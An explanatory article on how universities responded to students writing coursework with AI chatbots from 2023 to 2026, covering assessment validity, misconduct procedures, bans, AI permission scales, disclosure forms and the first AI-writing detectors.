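# University policies on coursework written with AI chatbots, 2023 to 2026

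## Coursework and cheating before ChatGPT

Coursework is graded work that students do in their own time without supervision, such as essays, reports and computer programs. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could write a passable essay on most undergraduate subjects in under a minute. Markers often could not tell that the student had not written it. Over the next four years universities and examination boards responded with bans, permission rules, detection software, disclosure forms, oral examinations and a return to supervised exams. The early responses relied heavily on measures that institutions had developed over decades to deal with students who copied their work or paid someone else to do it.

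### Why universities grade coursework

King Alfred School's *The Variety of Assessment Methods in Higher Education* (2024), a study of British degree courses, found coursework in every course sampled and traditional exams in 95.4% of them. About 15% of history courses and 40% of music courses had no traditional exam. Essays (86.7%) were the most common form of coursework, ahead of reports (62.5%).

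Universities set coursework largely for educational reasons. A three-hour exam can show what students remember and how quickly they can apply it, but it leaves no time to read widely, redraft or abandon a weak line of thought. Coursework allows for this because it runs over weeks. Lancaster University's *Assessment methods* describes it as work that students develop during directed study, with feedback along the way, and recommends reports for testing how well students develop arguments. Exams, however, push students to learn material thoroughly, according to guidance from the University of Birmingham, whereas students who earn most of their marks through the year tend to concentrate on the graded pieces and neglect the rest. *Reconsidering the role of high-stakes examinations in higher education* (Mulder and French, 2023) adds that logistics and resources also matter. Because of these competing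 considerations, most degrees use both exams and coursework.

### Assessment validity

Whatever the format, a grade is useful only if it shows that the student has the knowledge or skill it is supposed to certify. Specialists use the term "assessment validity" for the degree to which a grade does this. Suppose a history student receives a high mark for an essay on the causes of a war. The university, and later an employer, will take that mark as evidence that the student can build an argument by selecting facts, putting them in order and answering an objection. If a friend wrote the essay, the mark shows nothing about the student, even though the essay is just as good.

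Validity is a matter of degree. UNSW's *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute* traces this view to the measurement theorists Messick and Kane, who in the 1990s tied validity to how people interpret a result. Validity can also fail when nobody cheats. A timed exam may understate the ability of a disabled student who argues well but writes slowly.

In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) ask why cheating is wrong. Where universities mark against fixed standards, one student's unearned grade does not lower anyone else's, which weakens the common argument that cheating gives an unfair advantage. Students who take part-time jobs also miss out on learning, and nobody punishes them for it, so lost learning is not a convincing reason either. They find the damage to validity a stronger reason, because a university that certifies people who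 cannot do the work may send incompetent and even unsafe graduates into jobs. In their view, it follows that refusing credit for work of doubtful authorship is "simply assessment, not punishment", and that an anti-cheating measure can do harm if it discourages collaboration or shuts out disabled students. Others hold that cheating is morally wrong whether or not it makes grades less accurate, and university rules have mostly used terms that fit this view, such as offences, allegations and penalties.

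### Copying, and paying someone else

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints against universities in England and Wales. The examples of misconduct in its *Disciplinary procedures* include plagiarism, collusion and contract cheating. Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, collusion is working together on a task that each student should do alone, and contract cheating is submitting work that someone else has completed for the student.

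Clarke and Lancaster coined the term "contract cheating" in 2006, but the practice is much older, as ANZAM's *Contract Cheating* (2019) notes. The third party who does the student's work may be a commercial "essay mill", a freelancer on a jobs website, or an unpaid friend or relative. Doubts about authorship also predate widespread internet use. The education think tank EDSK recounts that in 1991, three years after the first GCSE exams in English schools, Prime Minister John Major was worried that other people were writing some pupils' coursework. In the mid-2000s schools moved much of that work into supervised conditions.

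### Text-matching software and honour codes

Universities relied mainly on text-matching software to detect copying, and Turnitin is the best-known brand. The program breaks a submission into short passages, searches for them in a store of web pages, publications and earlier student work, and produces a report that marks the matches and gives a similarity percentage. The OIA stresses that the software only identifies matching text, and that an academic must then decide whether the match is plagiarism, a properly referenced quotation or the legitimate product of group work.

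Text matching needs a source to match, and rewording weakens the match. *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021) reports a test of two commercial systems, PlagScan and Turnitin, on passages altered by automatic paraphrasing tools. PlagScan reported an average overlap of just 1% for text from one paraphrasing tool and 3% for another. Turnitin did far better on passages from Wikipedia, reporting a full match in almost all cases. Both systems caught longer passages more easily, but a few disguised paragraphs often fell below the reporting threshold. Universities had adopted detection systems on fairly thin evidence. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (2020) notes that, despite all the research on the subject, only a few studies had examined how well the products performed.

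Honour codes rely on students, rather than checks of their text, to prevent cheating. Students promise not to cheat and, often, to report those who do. A full honour system also has a student-run court and unsupervised exams, according to *The Evolution of Collegiate Honor Codes* (Merhar, Fash and Kuncel, 2024). Fortune (2026) reported that Princeton has given up unsupervised exams after 133 years. The College of William & Mary in Virginia adopted the first university code in 1779. Early codes protected a gentleman's reputation, and cheating became their main concern only in the twentieth century. By the 1990s, more than 1,000 American institutions, about 27%, had some kind of code.

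Evidence on whether honour codes reduce cheating is mixed. Donald McCabe, the leading American researcher on student cheating, surveyed more than 200 institutions between 1990 and 2008 and repeatedly found less cheating at those with a code. Other studies reviewed by Merhar and colleagues found no significant difference, and McCabe also found that some colleges with a strong culture of integrity but no code had less cheating than colleges whose students paid little attention to their code. Dawson and colleagues accept that codes are associated with less cheating but describe the reductions as very small. The effect of a code is also hard to separate from the effect of the college, because honour systems are typically found at small or medium-sized private institutions, where students are more likely to know one another. Getting students to report cheating was always a problem, and Stanford's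 first attempt at an honour system failed in the 1890s because students would not inform on their peers.

### How a misconduct hearing decides

When a marker suspects cheating, the case goes into a disciplinary procedure. The OIA's *The good practice framework* (2018) recommends no more than three stages (a preliminary investigation, a formal stage and an appeal), normally completed within 90 days. This structure has remained in use since chatbots arrived. The University of Oxford's *Academic Disciplinary Procedure* (2026), in force since September 2026, begins with an initial consideration, followed by formal consideration by a Proctor, one of the university's disciplinary officers, then a determination and any appeal.

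The university must tell the student in writing what it suspects and why, hand over its evidence and allow time for a reply. Minor cases can end there, with an admission or extra teaching on citing sources. In serious or disputed cases, a panel with no previous involvement questions the student, who may bring a companion and call witnesses. The panel then gives written reasons for its decision.

Many universities apply strict liability, under which the act alone is the offence, even if the student did not intend to cheat. The OIA gives the example of a student who forgets that she has notes in her pocket, discovers them during an exam and drops them on the floor without looking at them. She is guilty of bringing in unauthorised material, and her lack of intent affects only the penalty, in this case a mark of zero with the chance to resit.

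The university must prove that misconduct occurred. Students do not have to prove their innocence, although they may offer notes and drafts in support of their case, according to the OIA's *Academic misconduct*. The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning the panel must find it more likely than not that the student did what the university alleges. American institutions call this a "preponderance of the evidence", as in the New York Institute of Technology's *Burden of Proof Standard* and the Washington Administrative Code's *Standard of proof* (2014). A few set a higher standard. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Standard of Evidence* requires "clear and convincing" evidence, enough to produce a firm belief.

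Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard. The University of Alberta's *Proving Academic Misconduct* says the standards differ because a court can compel witnesses and imprison people, while a university has limited means of obtaining evidence and can affect only a student's status there. A change in that status may still affect the student's degree, career or visa, and the lower standard tolerates a good deal of error. If a panel was 60% sure of guilt in every case where it convicted, and judged its own certainty correctly, four in ten of those convictions would be wrong.

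The OIA says panels need evidence, and that the standard is higher than a belief that something is likely to have happened. A lecturer who thinks an essay is too good for its author should produce the student's other work for comparison. Awdry's (2026) *Role-specific guide to promoting academic integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct*, written for Australia's higher education regulator, requires stronger evidence when the possible outcome is more serious. It allows a finding of misconduct when there is reasonable cause, based on evidence, to think someone else did the work and the student cannot answer questions about its content or how they produced it.

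### How common cheating was before 2022

Estimates of how many students cheat depend heavily on the definition of cheating. Researchers often give students a list of forbidden acts and count anyone who ticks at least one. Dawson and colleagues point out that, with a long enough list, more than 90% of students count as cheats.

The most widely quoted figures come from McCabe's surveys in North America. *Facts & Statistics*, from the International Center for Academic Integrity, which McCabe founded, reports that more than 60% of university students admit to some form of cheating. Jacksonville University's *Did you know* gives the breakdown for about 71,300 undergraduates surveyed between 2002 and 2015: 39% admitted cheating on tests and 62% on written assignments. For some 17,000 graduate students, the figures were 17% and 40%. These samples do not represent all American students because they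 leave out first-year students, two-year colleges and institutions with honour codes, according to the University of Alabama's *International Center for Academic Integrity*. Only 19% to 20% of the undergraduates admitted to cheating five times or more. Results also vary widely between studies. A University of British Columbia summary of thirty years of research puts "serious" cheating on written work at 32% to 66%.

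Handing in an essay that someone else wrote was much rarer. In Australian self-report surveys, about 2% of students admitted to paying for work. Curtis, McNeill and colleagues suspected that this figure was too low. Their 2021 paper, *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*, surveyed 4,098 students at twelve Australian institutions using Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards respondents under a scoring rule designed to make honesty the best strategy. Students given this incentive were 2.46 times as likely to admit submitting ghostwritten work as students who answered an ordinary questionnaire. After also correcting for students who still did not admit to cheating, the paper estimated that 7.9% bought assignments and 11.4% submitted ready-made work from commercial file-sharing sites.

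These lower numbers are arguably the better baseline for later figures on AI. Submitting a chatbot's essay is closer to hiring a ghostwriter than to copying a few sentences without a citation, and the general figure exceeds 60% only because it includes such copying.

### What the chatbot changed

A large language model (LLM), the type of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Given an essay question, it calculates probabilities for the next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so two students who enter the same question receive different essays. The model can occasionally reproduce a passage that appeared many times in its training text, but most of its sentences are new. Text-matching software has no source to find for these, so an essay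 that a student did not write can receive a similarity score close to zero. Vendors soon offered AI-writing detectors, which estimate from the text alone whether AI wrote it.

Text-matching software had never worked well against competent ghostwriters, because their essays were also new text. Cost and the risk of exposure limited the trade. In the late 2010s, even cheap freelance writers charged around US$30 per thousand words, the customer had to wait for delivery, and at least one other person knew about the deal. Awdry lists the evidence such deals leave: payment receipts, order emails, screenshots of messages, and reports from the student's tutors, friends, partners or relatives.

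ChatGPT was free, answered within seconds and would rewrite a paragraph as often as the student liked. Students could use it without a seller or classmate knowing. Careless users still gave themselves away by leaving their instructions to the chatbot in the submitted text or by citing books that do not exist, but a few minutes of checking would remove both. The record of the conversation stayed in the student's account and on the company's servers, and the university had no power to demand it. Universities still had to prove misconduct, but in many cases the only evidence they could now put before a panel was the essay and the student's account of how they wrote it.

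## From bans to permission scales and disclosure rules, 2023 to 2026

Universities first responded to ChatGPT by rewriting their rules, which was quicker and cheaper than redesigning courses. Some banned AI in coursework within weeks. Over the next three years many universities, including some that had never banned it, adopted rules that permit AI for some assignments and ask students to report how they used it. These rules gave markers no new way to tell who had written an essay. Specialists disagree about how much a rule can achieve when nobody can check whether students follow it.

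### The first bans

In late January 2023, Sciences Po, a Paris university specialising in the social sciences, barred students from using ChatGPT for written work or presentations "without transparent referencing", except for course purposes under a course leader's supervision. Reuters' *Top French university bans use of ChatGPT to prevent plagiarism* (2023) described a ban on all AI tools, but read literally, the rule allowed students to use ChatGPT if they cited it openly. Students who hid their use risked expulsion, possibly from French higher education as a whole, although Sciences Po did not specify how it would track use.

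The University of Hong Kong (HKU) went further in February. *About ChatGPT*, by its vice-president for teaching and learning, Ian Holliday, prohibited AI tools in all classroom work, coursework and assessment unless the course instructor gave written permission. He presented this as a stopgap, because the semester had already begun and a long-term policy would take time. HKU had no specific offence for unauthorised AI use, so Holliday classed it as plagiarism. The university defined plagiarism as using "another person's work" without acknowledgement, and he told staff to treat a chatbot as another person. Teachers who suspected AI use could seek further evidence by questioning the student or setting an extra oral or supervised written exam.

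Hong Kong Baptist University announced its own ban the following week, according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s Baptist University bans students from using ChatGPT for class work* (2023). Other universities in the city left the decision to teaching staff. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology let them write their own guidelines, the South China Morning Post reported, while students at the Chinese University of Hong Kong needed a tutor's permission. In March the Education University of Hong Kong allowed AI in assignments if students declared it and reflected on how they had used it, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong Education University approves use of ChatGPT in coursework despite bans* (2023).

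### Why bans gave way

HKU dropped its ban on 3 August 2023. According to RTHK's *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023), Holliday said that in February the university had lacked policies to make AI use fair for all students, and that a staff trial had since shown fair use was possible. Fairness here largely meant equal access, and The Standard's *HKU makes U turn to allow ChatGPT use* reported that students would be able to ask the AI tools up to 20 questions a month. Lingnan University, also in Hong Kong, had already reversed its ban.

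Other educators gave more general reasons for moving away from bans. In *The AI Assessment Scale*, Leon Furze (2023) recalls a discussion with teaching staff at Edith Cowan University in Australia, who felt that a simple yes-or-no rule on AI use would be unsustainable. In *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024) argue that AI detectors are too unreliable to enforce a ban and that students will encounter AI throughout their lives whether or not a lecturer allows it. They also think that policies that frame AI use as misconduct encourage students to hide even uses their lecturers permit.

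The Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive British universities, adopted its *Principles on the use of generative AI tools in education* in July 2023. Its members promised to teach students and staff about AI, adapt teaching and assessment, support equal access, uphold academic integrity and share what they learned. All 24 had reviewed their conduct policies, and they promised to let students ask about particular uses without fear of a penalty. The group left detailed rules, such as whether a student may use a chatbot to outline an essay, to universities and departments because appropriate uses differ between subjects.

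In practice, whether students could use AI often depended on their lecturer. Katie Sabourin's *From Caution to Adoption* (2026) tracked instructors' AI policies at one small private university, using more than 3,300 syllabi from five semesters. The share of courses that banned AI outright fell from 57% in autumn 2023 to 23% two years later. Courses that required students to use AI rose from 14 to 79 (3% to 8%), and syllabi with no AI policy fell from 107 out of 550 to 23 out of 866.

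Part of the fall in bans came from a change in the options instructors had. Until summer 2024 they had to choose one rule for the whole course. After that they set rules for each assignment and could combine them, and outright bans dropped from 52% to 32% of courses in the first semester. The later drop, from 34% in spring 2025 to 23% that autumn, is better evidence that instructors changed their minds, because the options stayed the same. Over the year to autumn 2025, however, the share of courses that prohibited AI for at least one assignment rose from 52% to 59%, as more instructors banned it for some assignments and allowed it for others.

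### How a permission scale works

Instructors who set a different AI rule for each assignment can use a permission scale, a set of labelled levels, to tell students which rule applies. A simple traffic-light scheme has three levels: red for no AI, amber for some uses and green for free use. The AI Assessment Scale has five. Furze wrote the first version in spring 2023 and developed it with Mike Perkins, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh, who were working at or with British University Vietnam. By 2026 it had appeared in more than thirty languages, according to *Structuring Transparency* (2026), a paper on disclosure forms.

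The scale originally used traffic-light colours too, from red through three shades of amber to green. Perkins, Roe and Furze revised it substantially in 2024. The table compares the original rules with the current ones. *The AI Assessment Scale* (Perkins, Furze and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current rules in a one-page version for students.

| Level | Original version (2023) | Current version (2024) |
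|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI at any point | No AI at any point, in a controlled environment |
| 2 | AI for ideas and structure, with no AI content in the submission | AI for planning, outlining and initial research, with a submission that shows how the student developed the ideas |
| 3 | AI to edit the student's own text, with the unedited original in an appendix | AI to help draft, refine and evaluate the work, with the student critically evaluating and modifying the output |
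| 4 | AI to complete specified parts, which the student cites and discusses | AI for any part of the task, under the student's direction |
| 5 | AI throughout, with no need to say which content it produced | New uses of AI that students and teachers may design together |

With most of the changes, Perkins and colleagues in effect admitted that nobody could enforce the original limits. They dropped the appendix at Level 3 because no detection method could reliably verify that a student had written the "original" without AI. They moved Level 1 into supervised rooms because simply declaring a take-home task AI-free was no longer workable. They dropped the traffic-light colours partly because red suggested that AI was bad and green that it was good, whereas they consider no level better than another. They accept that the colours may still suit younger pupils and small, supervised classes.

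The lecturer has to decide what an assignment should test before choosing a level. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) sets out three questions to answer in order: what students should learn, whether AI can already do that work, and what kind of task would provide evidence that a student can do it. The lecturer decides whether to prohibit, limit, permit or require AI only after answering them. Perkins and colleagues give the example of a writing course that assesses control of sentence structure and grammar. Software could supply both, so students write by hand under supervision. On a film course, the lecturer lets students plan a storyboard with AI because their grasp of shot sequence and pacing will still show.

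The University of Oxford made a version of this process compulsory from the 2025/26 academic year. Its *AI use in summative assessment* requires anyone who sets work that counts towards a grade to state whether and how students can use AI, and to check that the task and marking criteria fit that decision. If they permit AI, they must also ensure that all students have basic access to suitable tools and specify what kind of declaration students should submit. Oxford suggests a category system as one way to meet the requirement, but does not impose a single scale.

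### One essay at five levels

Suppose a lecturer sets a 2,000-word history essay on the causes of a war. At Level 1 of the current scale, the student writes the essay in a supervised room without AI, so it is no longer coursework. At Level 2 she can ask a chatbot for causes, arguments and an outline, then develop them herself. At Level 3 she can have the chatbot draft a paragraph on the alliance system, but she must check its claims and rework it. At Level 4 the chatbot can write the entire draft, and the lecturer grades how well she directed it and how critically she judged its output. At Level 5 she and the lecturer might replace the essay with something new, such as a simulation in which AI plays the rival governments.

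Levels 2 and 3 are the hardest to separate. If a student asks a chatbot for an outline and gets one in full sentences, she has a partial draft. Once she pastes it into her document, only she knows how much of it she rewrote. Perkins and colleagues concede that separating planning from writing may not be technically feasible, and recommend grading the planning itself.

Grammar tools blur the boundary further. Correcting a spelling mistake leaves the essay the student's own work, but a tool that offers to make a sentence clearer may replace half its words. A student who accepts forty such suggestions ends up with prose partly written by software. A business school's *Guidance on the Appropriate Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) tells dissertation students that once AI rewords something, the work is "no longer your own". The rule is clear, but it covers functions that many people now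 use without thinking of them as AI.

Some universities have tried to distinguish "assistive" tools, which correct a text, from "generative" ones, which produce it. The *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) of Yeshiva University in New York deliberately makes no such distinction, because companies increasingly build assistive tools on generative models. It instead regulates what students do with the tools. At UG 0, the default when an instructor has not stated a level, students may not use AI. UG 1 allows them to use it to correct the grammar and vocabulary of text they have already written, UG 2 adds brainstorming and outlining, and UG 3 adds help with drafting. At UG 4, the assignment requires students to use AI.

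Yeshiva University exempts some minor uses of AI. Students may use spellcheck, grammar underlining and autocomplete of a few words, but only if these come with the word processor they are using. The university also exempts AI summaries that appear unrequested in search results. A history student writing an AI-free essay may therefore read the AI summary above her search results for "causes of the First World War". If she asks a chatbot to summarise one of the articles below it, she breaks the rule, even if the two summaries are almost identical. Instructors can withdraw an exemption when it would defeat the purpose of the task, as spellcheck would in a language course.

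The two scales also differ on whether planning or polishing is the more serious kind of help. Yeshiva places polishing a text below planning it, while the original AI Assessment Scale put planning at Level 2 and editing at Level 3. At Yeshiva each level normally includes the permissions below it, so a student who is only allowed to polish her essay with AI is not allowed to ask it for an outline. Under the original scale, permission to plan with AI did not extend to polishing. Either order can be justified, because a lecturer may mainly want to assess the structure of a history essay but the sentences in a writing course. A student who moves between departments or universities cannot assume that "Level 2" means the same thing in each.

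Yeshiva University students who are unsure about a rule on AI use can ask their instructor, and the university will never hold a good-faith question against them. A student who follows the instructor's written answer is fully protected. If no answer arrives before the deadline, she must follow the strictest reasonable reading of the rule and note in her submission that she asked.

### Disclosure forms and the students who leave them blank

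A permission scale sets out how students may use AI. In a disclosure, which British universities often call a declaration, students state whether and how they used it. Yeshiva requires one at every level above UG 0. Students must name the tools and explain how they used them, but do not have to submit prompts or chat histories with the assignment. They should keep their drafts and notes, which the university can request if it opens an inquiry. *Structuring Transparency* proposes tailoring the form to each task by listing the activities for which students might have used AI.

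Some evidence suggests that students cooperate. Times Higher Education's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* describes a course that took this approach with 214 students across two yearly intakes, and the teacher reports that they responded well. In the University of Cape Town's *Demonstrating responsible AI use*, a case study of another course, every student completed the form and only a handful seemed dishonest. But a teacher's impression is a weak test of honesty, because teachers will not notice the students who conceal AI use most successfully.

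Chahna Gonsalves of King's Business School in London found far less cooperation. In her 2024 study, 74% of the students who had used AI did not declare it on a form they had to complete, QS Insights Magazine reported. She stresses that the school introduced the form in about 2023 as an exploratory step, when it did not yet know how students were using AI, so the figure should not be applied to all universities in 2026. The students who did not declare their use were not necessarily trying to deceive. Loughborough University points out that students may misunderstand the rules or forget the requirement, or may deliberately hide use they know is inappropriate.

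Students may also expect people to trust them less if they admit using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one when someone disclosed AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments, students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed AI use 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure was mandatory or worded more mildly, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text. It fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

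These examples mostly concern professionals, and the experiments measured trust rather than marks, so they do not show that lecturers mark down students who disclose, though they do suggest why a student might fear it. Exposure loses more trust than disclosure, but that is a reason to disclose only if exposure is reasonably likely. If exposure did a student five times as much harm as disclosure, concealment would still do less harm on average unless lecturers caught more than one in five of the students who tried it. Many students will be honest without making this calculation, but the form gives those who do make it no extra reason to be honest.

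Critics also question the value of a completed form. A contributor to Times Higher Education argues that a table of prompts or a long appendix of transcripts does little to demonstrate judgement. In *Proof or it didn't happen*, Webb-Davies objects to the common practice of combining declarations with markers' hunches about style, which she thinks can catch only honest students and incompetent AI users. Clear, consistent rules may encourage disclosure. Student Voice AI's *Consistent GenAI governance is associated with student trust and disclosure* summarises a study by Wanqing Xia and Wei Wei, which found that students who saw the rules as consistent were more open about their AI use, although students who are already trusting may judge the rules more kindly.

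### What students say about the rules

In early 2026, Wonkhe, a British higher education publisher, surveyed 1,055 students at 52 institutions and held focus groups with student representatives for *Trained to stop learning*. Wonkhe concluded that almost every institution had an AI policy but almost none of the policies worked in practice. Students described tiered frameworks, declaration forms and module guidance that contradicted one another and did not make clear what they could do on a particular assignment.

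One student emailed her department to ask what an assignment allowed. Staff referred her to the academic integrity lead, who also ran the module, but when she asked him, he told her to ask the academic integrity lead. She gave up, avoided AI entirely and stayed up all night to finish. Another student had used AI to reorganise an argument based on the student's own ideas and analysis, and could not tell whether that counted as acceptable editing. Wonkhe found that students understood the common phrase "your own work" in at least five ways, including that the ideas must be theirs or that the wording must be.

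This uncertainty hurts cautious students most. One left an AI transcription out of a dissertation because neither student nor supervisor knew whether the rules allowed it, and believed the dissertation missed a distinction as a result. A languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect the mark. A postgraduate who had used AI but had to sign a statement that she had not concluded that "you guys want us to lie to you". Second-language writers face their own version of the problem. One international student in the survey used AI to make sure ideas came across as intended in an unfamiliar language. Çelik (2026) argues in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies* that a choice between "permitted" and "cheating" ignores what such students are learning.

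Wonkhe recruited its respondents through students' unions, and the most vivid cases come from the focus groups, so the report is better evidence of how rules fail than of how often they fail. An American survey that Sabourin cites had more positive results, with 87% of students saying they knew when they could use AI and 41% saying they knew because of the syllabus. The two results are compatible if many students feel sure of the rule but would disagree with their lecturer about what it covers.

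### Can instructions make a grade valid?

Thomas Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that better wording would not solve the underlying problem. Dawson also led the work on assessment validity described earlier, and Liu co-wrote the University of Sydney's two-lane model, under which every task is either secure or open. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI lets students complete many tasks without the ability that the grade is supposed to certify, so the grade may not be valid.
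2. Traffic lights, permission scales and declarations change what teachers tell students about a task, but leave the task itself as it was. Corbin and his co-authors call these "discursive" changes.
3. A discursive change protects validity only if students understand the instruction and choose to obey it, and the university can check that they did.
4. Universities cannot count on any of this. Labels broad enough for every department are ambiguous in a particular essay, students have strong incentives to ignore them, and no dependable check exists.
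5. Discursive changes therefore cannot secure validity. A "structural" change can, because it alters how students must carry out the task and does not depend on their willingness to follow instructions.

They call the result of relying on instructions an "enforcement illusion". Drivers stop at a red light partly because police and cameras enforce it. A red label on an essay question has no such enforcement, but a university that uses one may believe it has secured the assessment when it has only told students the rules. Future Campus' *AI forces assessment of process* lists some of the structural changes they propose: supervising students while they produce part of a take-home essay, asking random questions in person after an online quiz, and having a tutor sign off a lab report as students work on it.

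Evidence from students partly supports the point about compliance. In a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities, 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Almost a third of respondents did not use AI at all. These figures imply that a little over a fifth of all respondents gave no such assurance, and people tend to understate their own rule-breaking. In research at the London School of Economics in 2023, Litvinaite found that students did not necessarily feel strongly obliged to obey course rules, especially rules that seemed to hold back learning or conflict with practice at work. Most students may well comply, but markers cannot tell which essays came from those who did, so the minority weakens the evidence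 behind every grade.

The creators of the AI Assessment Scale largely accept this. Furze (2025), in *How (not) to use the AIAS*, writes that many students will keep to the level they are given but "a sizeable number won't", and that the scale was never meant to secure an assessment. He wants lecturers to choose a level and then redesign the task, the evidence they collect and the marking criteria to fit it. A lecturer who does this has made a structural change, so the disagreement is mainly about lecturers who announce a level without changing the assignment.

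In *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan thinks the argument is slightly overstated. If most students want to learn and follow the rules, telling them clearly what is acceptable has value even when nobody can force the rest to obey. Discussing the rules also gives students and staff a chance to develop shared norms. Clear expectations can also help a university specify more precisely, in its misconduct procedures, what a student did wrong.

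His point about procedures matters most under strict liability. A panel cannot fairly disregard intent when a student asked AI to tidy her paragraphs under a rule that said only "your own work". Clear rules are still needed after structural changes to assessment, since even a supervised exam needs a list of what students may bring into the room. These needs count against the tendency of Corbin and his co-authors to treat the time universities spend on clear rules as wasted, though such rules cannot justify a grade that rests on instructions alone.

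Carrigan also doubts that universities can restructure assessment quickly. He has run a large postgraduate programme and says it is extremely hard to follow how each student's work develops in a big cohort. Universities then use digital platforms to manage the load, which brings back the uncertainty about authorship that they were trying to remove. He believes the approach works reliably only with small classes and stable relationships between teachers and students, as at Oxford and Cambridge, and he worries that trust in degrees could collapse before other universities finish restructuring.

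Wonkhe's focus groups nevertheless offer some support for changing the task. Students who knew they would later have to show their understanding in person described using AI to test themselves, produce counter-arguments and check their reasoning. When they didn't expect to have to show their understanding in person, they described using it on autopilot.

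## The first AI-writing detectors, 2023

Rules on AI use gave markers no way to check whether students had obeyed them. In the first four months of 2023, a Princeton student, OpenAI, and Turnitin, the best-known seller of text-matching software, each released a tool meant to detect AI writing. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* pointed out that such a detector, unlike text-matching software, has no copied source to show the marker. Lecturers and students therefore have nothing to check the result against, and the likelihood that a flagged student cheated depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and how many students are cheating.

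### How a detector scores a text

A detector can feed a finished essay into a language model and record the probability the model assigns to each word, given the words before it. Chatbots pick probable words more consistently than people do, so a run of high probabilities suggests that a chatbot wrote the text.

The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) describe calculating it by averaging the logarithms of the word probabilities over the text, reversing the sign and exponentiating the result.

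perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(word i, given all earlier words) )

Here N is the number of words or word fragments. Suppose the model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, as if the writer had chosen each word from four equally likely candidates. If the probabilities are 1/4, 1/64, 1/8 and 1/32, the perplexity is 16, and a detector would treat the phrase as more likely to be human-written. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", the variation between sentences, because people tend to mix long and short sentences more than chatbots do.

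Predictability also varies with the kind of writing. Al Ali and colleagues measured the logarithm of perplexity in Czech texts and found that it averaged 2.14 for AI-generated text and 3.30 for human writing from newspapers, magazines and books. Student thesis abstracts published in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34. A cut-off halfway between the first two figures would have labelled most of those abstracts as AI-written.

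A developer can instead train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. OpenAI took a language model and trained it further on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI. Training adjusts the program's internal settings until it separates the two groups well. Developers don't specify which features it should use, so they can't easily explain why it flagged a particular essay. A classifier may also do badly on writing unlike its training examples, and OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) warned that it is sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer on such writing.

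Turnitin trained a classifier to pick up differences in word probability. According to a question-and-answer sheet that Turnitin (2023) issued for the launch, the program works in these steps:

1. It cuts the submission into segments of a few hundred words, which overlap so that it can judge each sentence in context.
2. It gives each sentence a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).
3. It averages the scores over all the segments and reports the percentage of the text that AI probably wrote.

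The program skips lists, tables, poetry and computer code. It treats an essay of only a few hundred words as a single segment, so it tends to label the whole essay either AI-written or human-written. An essay that a student wrote partly with AI could therefore be labelled entirely AI-written.

### Where to set the threshold

A detector flags an essay as AI-written when the essay's score passes a threshold that the developer chooses. Some students write predictably and some chatbot text is unusual, so the scores of student and chatbot essays overlap, and any threshold will misclassify some of them.

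If a detector scores 1,000 student essays and 1,000 chatbot essays from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50, it might catch 900 of the chatbot essays but also wrongly flag 80 of the student essays. Raising the threshold to 90 might cut the wrong flags to 5, but the detector might then catch only 600 of the chatbot essays. The developer can reduce both kinds of error together only by making the scores more accurate, for example by requiring longer texts.

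OpenAI and Turnitin both chose high thresholds to protect honest students. Turnitin accepted that it would miss up to 15% of AI-written text to keep its false positive rate (the share of human-written texts wrongly labeled as AI-written) below 1%. Such detectors therefore miss some chatbot essays by design, and the lack of a flag is weak evidence that the student wrote the essay.

### GPTZero, OpenAI's classifier and Turnitin's indicator

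Edward Tian, a 22-year-old computer science student at Princeton, released GPTZero on 2 January 2023. It scored text on perplexity (how unpredictable the words are to a language model) and burstiness (how much that varies between sentences). More than 30,000 people tried it within a week, according to Michigan Public's *A college student created an app* (2023), and Tian acknowledged that it was not foolproof. He reported a false positive rate below 2%, but iSchools' *News Feature* explains that this came from a test on BBC articles and ChatGPT articles written from the same headlines. Student essays differ a good deal from professional journalism. Later that winter GPTZero claimed to classify 99% of human-written and 85% of AI-written articles correctly, Times Higher Education reported. In *new year, new features, new model*, Tian conceded that the first version had performed poorly on short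 texts and lightly edited AI text, and promised that a new model would fix this.

OpenAI released its own classifier on 31 January. On what the company called a "challenge set" of English texts, it labelled 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human-written text as likely AI-written. The company advised against using it as the main basis for a decision and called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making its systems safe, said it "will be wrong sometimes", Fortune (2023) reported. On 20 July OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy". Quill.org and CommonLit, two education organisations, also closed their joint detector that summer, saying that AI tools had become too sophisticated for detection, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023).

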